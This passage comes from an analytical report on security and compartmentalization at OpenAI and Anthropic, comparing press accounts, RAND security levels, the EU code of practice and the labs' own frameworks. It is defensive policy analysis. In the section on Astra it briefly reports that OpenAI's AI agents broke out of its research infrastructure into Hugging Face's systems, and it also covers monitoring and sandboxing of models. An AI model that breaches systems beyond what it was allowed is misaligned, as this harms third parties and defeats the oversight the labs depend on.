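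No second source confirms the figure of a quarter. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" in which more than 250 people looked for weaknesses across more than 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. This may be the same effort, but OpenAI does not say what share of its engineers took part.

Most of the work OpenAI describes was finding and fixing flaws that an attacker could exploit, which a company can do without changing what its own employees are allowed to read. OpenAI also says defenders have an advantage over attackers because they have direct access to their own code and can set AI agents to search it for flaws. Using agents this way to guard against intruders can conflict with compartmentalization, because an agent that checks the entire codebase has to read all of it, and anyone who can direct that agent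 may be able to learn what it has read.

OpenAI announced another security sprint in early November, after Reuters asked for comment. Its post, which Mediafax reproduces, promised rewards of up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. OpenAI's partner is Cathedral Systems, a start-up that had recently said it hacked Anthropic.

### Whether the two pictures of OpenAI conflict

The accounts contradict each other outright only if OpenAI uses tenting on every project, as SiliconANGLE's summary implies. The insider who complained about tenting did not say how many projects it covered.

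The accounts might also describe different periods, with OpenAI open at first and closed later. Reuters's sources said that employees had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and much of their account is in the past tense. Tenting reportedly began in the summer of 2024. A change over time probably explains some of the difference between the accounts, particularly on research notes, where the company and one of the five sources both describe tighter access. It cannot explain all of the difference, because the monorepo was still in use when Hacktron reached it in July 2026.

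More of the evidence fits the reading that OpenAI is a largely open company with a few closed projects. A tented project would keep its code in its own repository, and only people admitted to the project could open it or discuss the work. Most other engineering would happen in the monorepo, where staff could see one another's work. Employees inside and outside a tent could then honestly give reporters very different descriptions of the company.

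In its reply to Reuters, OpenAI described almost exactly this arrangement. The company had an interest in making its controls sound strong, but one of the critical insiders agreed that it had restricted sensitive work. GitHub's design also makes the reply more believable, because OpenAI would need a separate repository to hide a project's code from other engineers. Reuters's 2024 reporting on the secrecy around Strawberry suggests that at least one project was closed while the company as a whole had a reputation for openness.

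Five people said sensitive projects were visible in the monorepo, but OpenAI said that much of its most sensitive work was elsewhere. They may disagree about what counts as sensitive, or closed projects may have left traces in shared code. For example, a team developing a new training method might keep it in a separate repository but still have to modify training software that other teams use. An engineer who noticed those changes could guess at the method without having access to the project. No source reports that this happened.

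Several findings would count against this reading. If Strawberry's code was in the monorepo while staff were under orders not to discuss it, then tenting restricted what they could say but did little to restrict what they could see. Notes on its training method in a company-wide Slack channel would suggest the same. If most of OpenAI's researchers worked inside tents, or if the monorepo held little except routine product code, the company was much less open than Reuters's sources suggested.

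Records of who could open which repository in the summer of 2024 would settle much of this, but none are public. Reuters does not name any sensitive project that its sources could see in the monorepo, so outsiders cannot compare the two accounts on any specific project.

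## What security standards ask of AI companies

Security standards give some idea of what strict secrecy would involve, which makes the conflicting accounts of OpenAI easier to judge. RAND, an American research organization, has published two sets of security levels for AI companies, the first for model weights and the second for algorithmic secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security.

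### Five levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grades protection in levels, according to the attacker each should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The figures are rough comparisons.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
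| SL3 | Criminal group | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL3 | Company insider | Usually 1 | Varies | Small, but with access already |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking group | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The two lowest levels offer little protection against employees. At SL1, RAND recommends limiting people to the access they need, but based on a few broad roles such as engineering or human resources, so a repository that every engineer can read would qualify. RAND warns that SL2 does not account for insiders at all, although they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2 in full and still have no real defence against a researcher who wanted to steal its weights.

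SL3 is the first level at which RAND counts insiders as attackers. At this level, RAND mainly advises cutting the number of people with access to the weights and requiring those who keep access to work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. It also recommends multiparty authorization, which prevents one person from carrying out a sensitive action alone, a program to detect insider threats, and searches of the premises by guards for intruders and unauthorized devices.

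RAND's isolation measures begin at SL4, where the company keeps the weights in isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, it stores them on a network with no outside connection and supervises everyone who enters the room. RAND makes an exception for weights in production use, so even SL5, the strictest level, would not require a company to take all its computers offline, which some press summaries suggested OpenAI had done.

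RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented information.

These levels apply only to the theft of weights. RAND deliberately left out model architecture, training data and source code, and considered architecture harder to protect than weights, partly because many more people need to know it. A company that met SL4 for its weights could still let every researcher see its training methods.

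RAND consulted 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Those 14 knew the systems well, but their employers would have to pay for whatever the report recommended. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought model weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting the rate of outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and damaging to legitimate work.

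### Levels for algorithmic secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) covers much of what the first RAND report, published two years earlier, left out. It defines "algorithmic insights" as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, and proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to protect them against the same five classes of attacker. It calls compartmentalization the "central organizing principle" for protecting these insights, because a company cannot gather them in one place the way it can with weights.

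Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain the levels through a fictional company whose training team has found a much cheaper method for training models. A researcher on the data team needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of data. If the company has no controls, a colleague pastes the entire method into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1, the company's logins are secure, but the researcher can still open the training team's repository and read everything in it.

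At ISL2, an employee on another team cannot open the repository. Her manager contacts the training team's leader, who sends a summary that answers her question without revealing the training recipe. This is the simplest form of need-to-know, and it depends on managers' judgment. At ISL3, each team's secrets have a codeword, a list of people with access and a separate confidentiality agreement. Someone on the training team prepares a summary that omits the sensitive details. The company's monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material.

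The table sets the main measures for weights beside those for algorithmic secrets.

| Level | Model weights (RAND, 2024) | Algorithmic secrets (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access by broad job role; a log of who opened the weights | Secure logins, but no compartments |
| 2 | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres | Need-to-know sharing between teams |
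| 3 | Insider-threat program; multiparty authorization; searches for unauthorized devices | Compartments with codewords and access lists; monitoring of staff behaviour; screening of new hires |
| 4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; biometric entry to high-risk areas; two-person access to the most sensitive secrets |
| 5 | No outside network connection, except in production; supervised access for everyone | No one in more than one top compartment; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

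Need-to-know appears at ISL2, one level before insiders count as attackers. At that level, it is meant to limit what an outsider gains by breaking into one employee's account. A thief who took over the data researcher's account would find her team's files and the summary, but not the recipe. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is an example of the problem, since the hacker reportedly learned about the company's technology from channels open to all staff.

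The reported rule on Strawberry resembles ISL3, but the press accounts do not establish whether OpenAI also had separate confidentiality agreements for each project or monitored what information passed between projects. ISL4 includes fingerprint scanners and offline networks for work on algorithmic secrets. Having fingerprint scanners would not be enough to put OpenAI at ISL4, because the company would also have to meet all the requirements of the lower levels.

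By contrast, if Reuters's sources were right about how much users of the monorepo could see, OpenAI was protecting some sensitive projects at little more than ISL1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade the protection of a particular secret against a particular attacker, so one company can be at ISL3 for one project and ISL1 for another. They also expect some companies to choose different levels for weights and ideas, for example aiming for level 4 for weights and level 2 for algorithmic secrets.

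AI tools that can read the whole codebase complicate compartmentalization. At ISL4, staff working on sensitive insights would have to give up coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers. An internal assistant could still have too much access, so a company would have to confine it to the same compartments as the person using it.

These measures become much more burdensome at the higher levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the first two levels as mostly an extension of ordinary good practice, but expect ISL4 and ISL5 to restrict travel, remote work and communication. The 20 experts in the study disagreed about whether the stricter measures would be worthwhile, and their recommendations roughly matched what they were used to. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered soundproofed rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping essential against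 foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

### What companies promise under the EU code

RAND cannot require AI companies to meet its 2024 benchmarks, which it describes as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more force because it is tied to the AI Act. Companies can choose whether to follow the code, but one that declines has to show by other means that it complies with the act.

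The safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Its lead drafters wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each signatory writes its own framework, which describes at a high level its safety and security measures and what it would add if its models became more dangerous. The signatory then reports to the EU's AI Office on the measures it has put in place.

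ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on AI policy, lists four of the chapter's security measures: "the protection against insider threats", reducing the risk that attackers exploit software flaws, preventing unauthorized network access, and protecting unreleased model parameters (weights). The appropriate measures depend on a stated "Security Goal". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also says the chapter covers insider risks, along with physical security.

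The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, as signatories of the EU code of practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. He added that signatories could expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines, so a company had reasons to sign even if it thought its security was already good enough.

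The European Commission says that companies that sign the code "signal their intent to adhere" to it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter could also shape the minimum standard that people outside Europe expect of frontier labs. Signatories' promises can have that effect before anyone has checked whether the companies are keeping them.

Companies also need documents to show regulators. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework with blanks for a company to fill in. The sample drew mainly on the EU chapter, but also on California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. METR warned that it might not fully comply with either and did not believe it would reduce risks to an acceptable level. A company could complete such a document in a few days, but building the controls it describes might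 take years.

### Protection against insiders, from advice to evidence

Both RAND reports and the EU chapter cover protection against insiders, and there is some public evidence about it at OpenAI, so it is a good example of how much a reader can infer from each kind of source.

To protect algorithmic secrets, RAND advises a company at ISL3 to screen new hires, make spot checks on employees and use software to look for unusual behaviour. The advice is evidence of what the experts considered necessary, not of what any lab does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but offer this as a guess and name no company.

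When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code, they promised to follow the code under frameworks they write themselves, not to follow RAND's list. Two companies could both promise to protect themselves against insiders but plan very different programs, one with strict compartments and another that relies mostly on watching for suspicious downloads. Both the RAND and EU documents mention "insider threats", but that does not mean the signatories have agreed to ISL3.

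The signature is also little guide to when the measures would be in place. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that signatories may need time to implement the code fully, and gives the cybersecurity measures as an example. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations took effect. During that year, a company could have signed in good faith before finishing its insider-threat program.

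Signatories have to report to the AI Office on the measures they have implemented, but the code preserves commercial confidentiality, and the AI Act restricts what the office can do with the information. These limits help keep the details from thieves, but the best evidence on whether a company has kept its promise may never become public.

OpenAI's insider-risk team had reportedly lost members by June 2025, before the code was published, so the team existed before OpenAI signed the code. The reports about this team and about staff vetting are public evidence of an insider-risk program, but they don't show whether the program worked or whether it would have met the code's requirements or RAND's.

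Tests would be better evidence that a compartment works. At SL3, RAND recommends hiring a skilled outside team to attack the company's defences, including by acting as a malicious insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a separate independent assessment of each compartment at ISL4. Suppose testers received an ordinary engineer's account and spent a month trying to learn a project's training method from shared code, Slack and the company's AI tools. If they failed, that would be some evidence that the compartment worked, at least against people with similar skills and time. If they succeeded, the company would know which route to close first.

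## What OpenAI says about its own controls

In mid-2024, about a year before the Financial Times wrote about tenting, OpenAI publicly described a rule that blocks outbound network connections by default and need-to-know limits on algorithmic secrets. OpenAI does not appear to have published any rule about which employees may discuss a project with one another. Tenting includes such a rule, which ordinary access control cannot provide.

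### Need-to-know before tenting

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, was the company's first plan for handling dangerous capabilities. It graded models by risk from low to critical. If a model reached "high" before safeguards were applied, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company promised to harden its security. It said this might require "compartmentalization", including limiting access to a named list of people, restricting who could see algorithmic secrets or model weights, and adding a strict approval process.

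That was a plan for the future, but a passing remark in the same document suggests that OpenAI already had compartments. The company promised to make its safety reports and decisions visible to staff, with redactions where needed because of "internal compartmentalization of research work". It would have had little reason to redact them if every employee could already see everyone else's research, though it may have been thinking of compartments it still planned to create.

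In a safety update for the AI Seoul Summit in May, OpenAI (2024) said it already limited access to its training environments and "high-value algorithmic secrets" to people with a need to know.

Both statements came before the summer of 2024, when România liberă says tenting began, so tenting was probably a stricter or more formal version of something OpenAI already did. OpenAI did not say which secrets it considered high-value, so its statement doesn't contradict insiders' accounts that engineers could see many other projects in a shared repository.

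### How researchers get access to model weights

OpenAI's fullest account of its internal access rules is *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), a post about the supercomputers it uses to train models. OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to apply "least privilege", the principle that people should have only the permissions their work requires. A researcher searches the service for a resource, and GPT-4 suggests a role that would grant access to it. Authorized staff then decide whether to approve the request. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires after a set time unless someone renews it.

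GPT-4's suggestions are meant to steer researchers towards specific roles instead of broad ones that give them far more access than they need. RAND's lowest security level, SL1, requires only broad roles, so AccessManager is designed to be stricter than SL1 on this point.

Expiry dates on permissions make stolen accounts less useful. Suppose 200 researchers each need a model's weights for two weeks a year, spread evenly over the year. If their permissions never expired, by the end of the year a thief could reach the weights through any of the 200 accounts. With two-week permissions, only about eight of the accounts would work at any moment. Expiry dates protect algorithmic secrets much less. If the 200 researchers had each read a training recipe instead, they would still remember its main ideas after their permissions ran out.

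OpenAI gives weights as its only example of a resource that needs several approvals, so it is unclear whether a researcher would need several approvals to read another team's training recipe. The approvals apply when OpenAI grants access. OpenAI does not mention requiring a second person to approve each time someone opens the files, so a researcher with a valid permission might be able to copy weights without anyone else's involvement. Monitoring could catch this, but OpenAI deliberately withholds details of how it detects misuse.

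OpenAI also says in the post that it may make exceptions when research requires them, provided that other controls compensate. It does not say how often it does so. It says a security consultancy has tried to break into the research environment, but it does not report the results.

### Blocked connections and offline computers

In its June 2024 post, OpenAI described its "deny-by-default egress policy" in almost the same words that press reports used in July 2025. OpenAI kept its list of approved destinations short by using private network links where available.

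Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* describes this policy as part of a security overhaul that OpenAI sped up after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, but OpenAI had published the policy seven months before that release. The company may have extended it later, since the post covers only the research environment, while SiliconANGLE describes a rule for internal systems in general. Or the newspaper's sources may have mentioned an old rule alongside new ones, leading readers to assume they were all new.

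OpenAI also discussed offline systems in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024). It called "airgap" an underspecified term and pointed out that both researchers and customers need the weights to be on connected computers. OpenAI instead wanted flexible isolation that would let AI systems work offline, which it thought might suit the most sensitive work.

At that time, this was a goal, one of six measures that OpenAI said would need more research and investment. For data centres, OpenAI also expected to need two-person rules and bans on carrying data-storage devices in or out. The insiders who spoke to the Financial Times a year later said that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers. Their account is more believable because it fits the plan.

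### The frameworks of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for an AI summit in Paris that February, named compartmentalization as one way to reduce the risks of possessing a powerful model. It also mentioned safeguards against insider threats and strict access controls for algorithmic secrets.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released that April, made the rules more specific. For models with "High" capability, those that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, OpenAI said it would limit access according to job function and need-to-know. It would also separate duties, so that no one person controls every step of a sensitive process, and regularly review who has access. It "may" also require extra approvals. The security appendix omits the 2023 version's references to algorithmic secrets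 and a named list of people.

It is hard to tell how binding these rules are. The appendix calls its examples illustrative, but its security section says OpenAI "will require" the practices it lists. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch complains that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This vagueness is a particular problem for need-to-know, because OpenAI decides what counts as a need. If OpenAI considers work anywhere in the shared codebase part of an engineer's job, letting that engineer read all of it does not break the rule.

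Compartments also affect what employees can learn about safety. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to make reports and decisions visible within the company, apart from redactions. Under the 2025 version, employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews them, but OpenAI may limit highly sensitive information even in the summary. An employee who suspects that OpenAI has underestimated a model's dangers may therefore have little evidence to judge by.

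OpenAI made its broadest promise in the May 2025 paper *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*. It said it would maintain "explicit and continuous oversight over all personnel with access" to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and that nobody would get access without its direct approval. The paper was about partnerships with foreign governments, and OpenAI said it was also working with the US officials who oversee export controls. Those officials would have worried mainly about people in partner countries obtaining the models.

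Oversight also differs from compartmentalization, because a company can watch every employee closely and still let all of them read everything. The reported cuts to OpenAI's insider-risk team came about a month after the paper, but they do not prove that the company broke its promise. The paper mentions using OpenAI's own models for oversight, so software may have taken over some of the team's work.

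In May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as the public summary of the one required under the EU code of practice. To protect against insiders, OpenAI says it screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. This confirms that OpenAI vets its staff, but not the Financial Times's report that it made the vetting stricter.

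The 2026 document has no rule about what one team may know of another's work. It lists weights, training data and customer data as critical assets but does not mention algorithmic secrets. The list is not exhaustive, and the EU code specifically calls for companies to protect unreleased weights. The omission probably has more to do with what regulators ask about than with any decision by OpenAI to stop protecting its methods.

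### Security changes around Astra

OpenAI announced stricter controls on 7 August 2026, after finding that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added stronger sandboxes, more barriers between risky work and the internet, and wider monitoring of models. If monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

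Nearly all of these controls limit what AI agents can do. A sandbox can prevent an agent from reaching another computer, but it doesn't stop a researcher from telling a colleague how the agent was trained. A rule against discussing Astra would not have prevented an agent from exploiting a software flaw, either.

Both kinds of control use permissions. OpenAI said it had reduced "standing privileges", permissions that remain active even when nobody needs them, but did not say whether these belonged to employees or to software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions. Such a search might find that an engineer still has access to a project she left a year ago. Whether it would flag a repository that every engineer can read depends on what OpenAI has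 told the models to treat as excessive.

The announcements followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into its research infrastructure and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident happened two years after OpenAI described its deny-by-default rule, and it is some of the best public evidence on whether the company's network controls work. According to Help Net Security, the agents combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown software flaws and credentials that had leaked online. Few employees could do the same, so the incident does not show that an ordinary insider could get data out.

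On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework requires safeguards at that level to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, but neither August announcement specifies which employees may know how Astra works. The November post that Mediafax reproduces is also about finding weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its rules for staff may change too.

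### Which reported measures OpenAI has confirmed

The word "tenting" does not appear in any of the 2024 posts, the February and May 2025 papers, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two August 2026 announcements or the security sections of the two Preparedness Frameworks. Its absence is only weak evidence against the press reports, because staff may use the word internally even if the company never uses it in public.

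The table compares the reported measures with OpenAI's own statements. "Confirmed" means only that OpenAI has said the measure exists.

| Reported measure | Closest statement by OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-by-default egress | A rule for the research environment (June 2024) | Confirmed there; wider use unanswered |
| Limits on access to sensitive algorithms | Need-to-know access to "high-value" secrets (May 2024) | Confirmed; coverage unanswered |
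| Staff vetting | Screening of employees and contractors (May 2026) | Confirmed; stricter checks unanswered |
| Data-centre security | Access controls and inspections (May 2026) | Confirmed in general terms |
| Offline computers | A goal for the most sensitive work (May 2024) | Unanswered |
| Projects open only to staff who are read in | "Internal compartmentalization of research work" (December 2023) | Unanswered |
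| Ban on discussing a project with other staff | None | Never described |
| Fingerprint scanners in offices | None | Never described |

OpenAI told Reuters in 2026 that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. This is further evidence of closed projects, but it does not establish that employees had to be read in before they could discuss them.

The reported growth of the security team also has some support. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* says the company is expanding its security program and invites engineers to apply. But a recruitment notice is weak evidence because it shows that a company wants to fill certain jobs, not what the people hired end up doing.

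OpenAI may have left out the rule about conversation because these documents mostly describe controls that leave a record an auditor can check, such as an approval or a blocked connection. A conversation between two colleagues usually leaves no record. OpenAI could have strictly enforced the rule on Strawberry and still had no reason to mention it to a regulator or a foreign government.

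## What Anthropic says about its own controls

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has come close to publicly describing a rule about what employees may tell one another. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that the company limited how many people knew each of its training secrets. Anthropic's later documents give much more detail about how it protects model weights, but little about who may learn how it trains its models.

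### Need-to-know in 2023

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how Anthropic had kept the design of its models from leaking. Amodei talked about "compute multipliers", design changes that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as extra computing power. He said that only people who needed to know about a particular multiplier knew about it, so very few people could leak all the secrets, though more could leak one. He called this the standard strategy of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and said Anthropic had introduced it over the previous few months.

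Amodei argued that if everyone in a company of 1,000 people knows every secret, the company is guaranteed to have both a leaker and a spy. Suppose such a company has ten secrets, and each employee has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking everything they know in a given year. If all 1,000 employees know all ten secrets, the chance of a leak that year is above 99%, and a single leaker can reveal all ten. If a different group of 20 people knows each secret, there is still a 63% chance that at least one gets out, but the company can expect to lose only about one secret a year.

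The calculation leaves out the few people who know everything. A spy would do best to recruit one of them or steal their credentials.

Amodei was in a good position to know whether the rule existed, and he was specific about what it covered. He also had a reason to make it sound effective, because Patel had just suggested that Anthropic's competitors were worse at keeping secrets. He gave no figures and did not explain how Anthropic enforced the rule, saying that details could help an adversary get around it.

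Amodei told Patel that AI companies can compete in public over safety research but have to do much of their security work quietly. As a result, outsiders mostly hear about a company's security when it fails.

Amodei was more open about the model weights. Anthropic had announced a "two key system" for access to them in a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*. Amodei said the company had adopted or was considering other measures, which it had not announced because adversaries might learn of them. He thought Anthropic's defences would stop most attacks, including those by a less determined state, but said that if a state made stealing the weights its top priority, "they would succeed."

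This admission is more credible than a boast because it could have put off customers. It also fits RAND's judgment a year later that no company could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states.

Anthropic aimed to make an attack on the company cost more than training a comparable model, but Amodei said it had not yet reached that goal. He agreed that frontier models at the time cost very roughly $100 million, which is ten times the budget RAND gives the attacker at SL4 and a tenth of the budget at SL5. The goal is much harder to apply to algorithmic secrets, because an employee who already knows a valuable method could sell it for far less than $100 million.

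### From a promise to a non-binding plan

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will use as its models become more dangerous. It groups them into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic (2023) published the first version that September. The company placed its models at ASL-2 and listed what it would do before training an ASL-3 model. It defined an ASL-3 model as one that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

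The list included internal compartmentalization. Anthropic promised that only people with a need to know would have access to training techniques and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are the settings developers choose for a training run, such as the model's size. The company had already begun classifying its proprietary data, but full compartmentalization of access to code "remains a goal".

This qualifies what Amodei told Patel. Anthropic may have restricted who heard about a compute multiplier while many engineers could still open the code that used it. Insiders' accounts suggest something similar at OpenAI.

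In 2023, Anthropic committed to having compartmentalization, among other measures, in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and said it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0 and described the security it was planning for ASL-3. The plan, preserved on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), includes "multiple clearance levels" and compartments that control access to training techniques and hyperparameters. It is more detailed than the 2023 promise, but Anthropic called it "non-binding".

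Anthropic's planned compartments also differ from OpenAI's reported tents in that they would divide information by type of asset rather than by project. Anthropic did not say how finely it would divide the types. If all training code counted as one type, a researcher cleared for it could read every project's training code.

By May 2025, the policy's security standard for ASL-3 required Anthropic to show that it was highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the standard from version 2.2 of the policy. The access controls Anthropic expected to need included encryption, physical security and minimizing the number of people with access to weights, but nothing specifically for training techniques. The 2023 promise therefore seems to have dropped out of the binding rules before Anthropic activated ASL-3 that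 month.

Anthropic's published summaries of the six later versions, from 2.1 to 3.3, do not mention compartments either. They cover only the main changes, and Anthropic may have kept or even tightened the need-to-know rule without promising to.

Whether a plan is binding matters most for enforcement. Under the first version of the policy, a designated officer had to tell the board each quarter about any shortcomings in carrying it out. Anthropic also has a procedure, expanded in 2026, for employees to report suspected violations. Abandoning a non-binding plan would not violate the policy, so there might be nothing to report.

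In October 2024, Anthropic listed several failures to comply during the policy's first year, including a set of tests that it finished three days late. None concerned compartments, but the promise about them did not yet apply because the company had not reached ASL-3.

### Which insiders the standard covers

Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also changed which employees the ASL-3 standard has to guard against. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

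The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. In the text that Anthropic reprints, a basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request it for a limited time. A skilled hacker in the sales department could therefore be a basic insider, while a junior researcher who can request temporary access is a sophisticated one.

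The standard now covers employees who would have to break into those systems, but not employees who could ask to use them. For example, the old wording covered a researcher with access to the weights who wanted to sell them to a rival company, because she was not working for a state, but the new wording excludes her. RAND's SL3, by contrast, includes insiders who already have access among the attackers a company should withstand.

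Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it, which is a reason for suspicion. A more charitable explanation is that protecting weights from people whose jobs require them is very difficult, and admitting this is better than claiming a protection that doesn't exist. Anthropic's two-party rule still covers these employees, since it applies to anyone who wants access to the weights. When it announced the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats.

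Critics have argued that Anthropic falls short even of the narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft or Amazon. This commitment is demanding because Anthropic depends on cloud providers for its data centres, and the providers' staff may have physical access to the machines. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the partners' arrangements.

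Anthropic's distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders is of little use for algorithmic secrets, because an employee without access to the weights may still know exactly how the company trained them.

### The ASL-3 measures of May 2025

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed them, but could not rule it out. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, intended mainly to stop capable non-state attackers from stealing model weights. The standard does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically. The table describes the four measures that Anthropic explains most fully and what each could do to protect a training method.

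| Measure | How it works | Protection for a training method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorization | Anyone who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval; access then expires | None, unless Anthropic also uses it for research files |
| Egress bandwidth controls | Limits on how fast data can leave | Very little, because a description of a method is small |
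| Approved-software lists | Employees' computers block programs that are not on the list | Some against malware; none against an employee who knows the method |
| Rules for changing code | Sensitive code has extra reviews, signed changes and a responsible team | Little, because the rules govern who changes code, not who reads it |

Amodei had described a two-key system two years earlier, so two-party authorization was not entirely new. The ASL-3 version automates the process, which may be what changed. Like OpenAI's similar rule, it might not stop someone from misusing a valid permission before that permission expires.

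Anthropic called the bandwidth controls "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief could hardly remove a model's weights without being noticed. In May 2025, it said it might eventually have to move the weights and other important assets to offline networks, and it regarded the bandwidth controls as a step towards this. OpenAI had similarly presented offline storage as a possibility a year earlier.

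Public evidence about enforcement is limited. Anthropic said it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", an unusually direct acknowledgement that some rules did not apply to everyone all the time. It did not say which rules. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5% to 10% range it had expected to need.

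Anthropic used simulated attacks to look for weaknesses in its controls, and outside auditors reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic did not publish the results in its report, so readers cannot tell how well the controls worked.

The report contains almost nothing about algorithmic secrets. Anthropic says its wider security program covers "non-model-weight IP", meaning intellectual property other than weights, but does not describe how. Some general measures, such as dividing the network into sections and giving employees only the permissions they need, could support compartments, but a company could use them and still let every researcher know every training method.

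It is therefore unclear what happened to the need-to-know rule that Amodei described in 2023, when Anthropic had about 150 people. In February 2025, he discussed espionage with Jordan Schneider on the ChinaTalk podcast but did not mention compartmentalization. He described Anthropic's security at the time as "strong but relatively ordinary" for a technology company, and treated preventing theft by states as a task for the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5.

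He also told Schneider why a thief might want more than the weights. He said running a stolen model would not be very difficult, but using it to develop the next one would be substantially harder. A rival that also stole the training methods could start on a successor much sooner.

### The roadmap and risk reports of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets detailed goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risks from its models. That April, Anthropic said it had achieved two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of "moonshot R&D projects" and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. The announcement does not describe the projects, so it is not evidence that Anthropic was building compartments.

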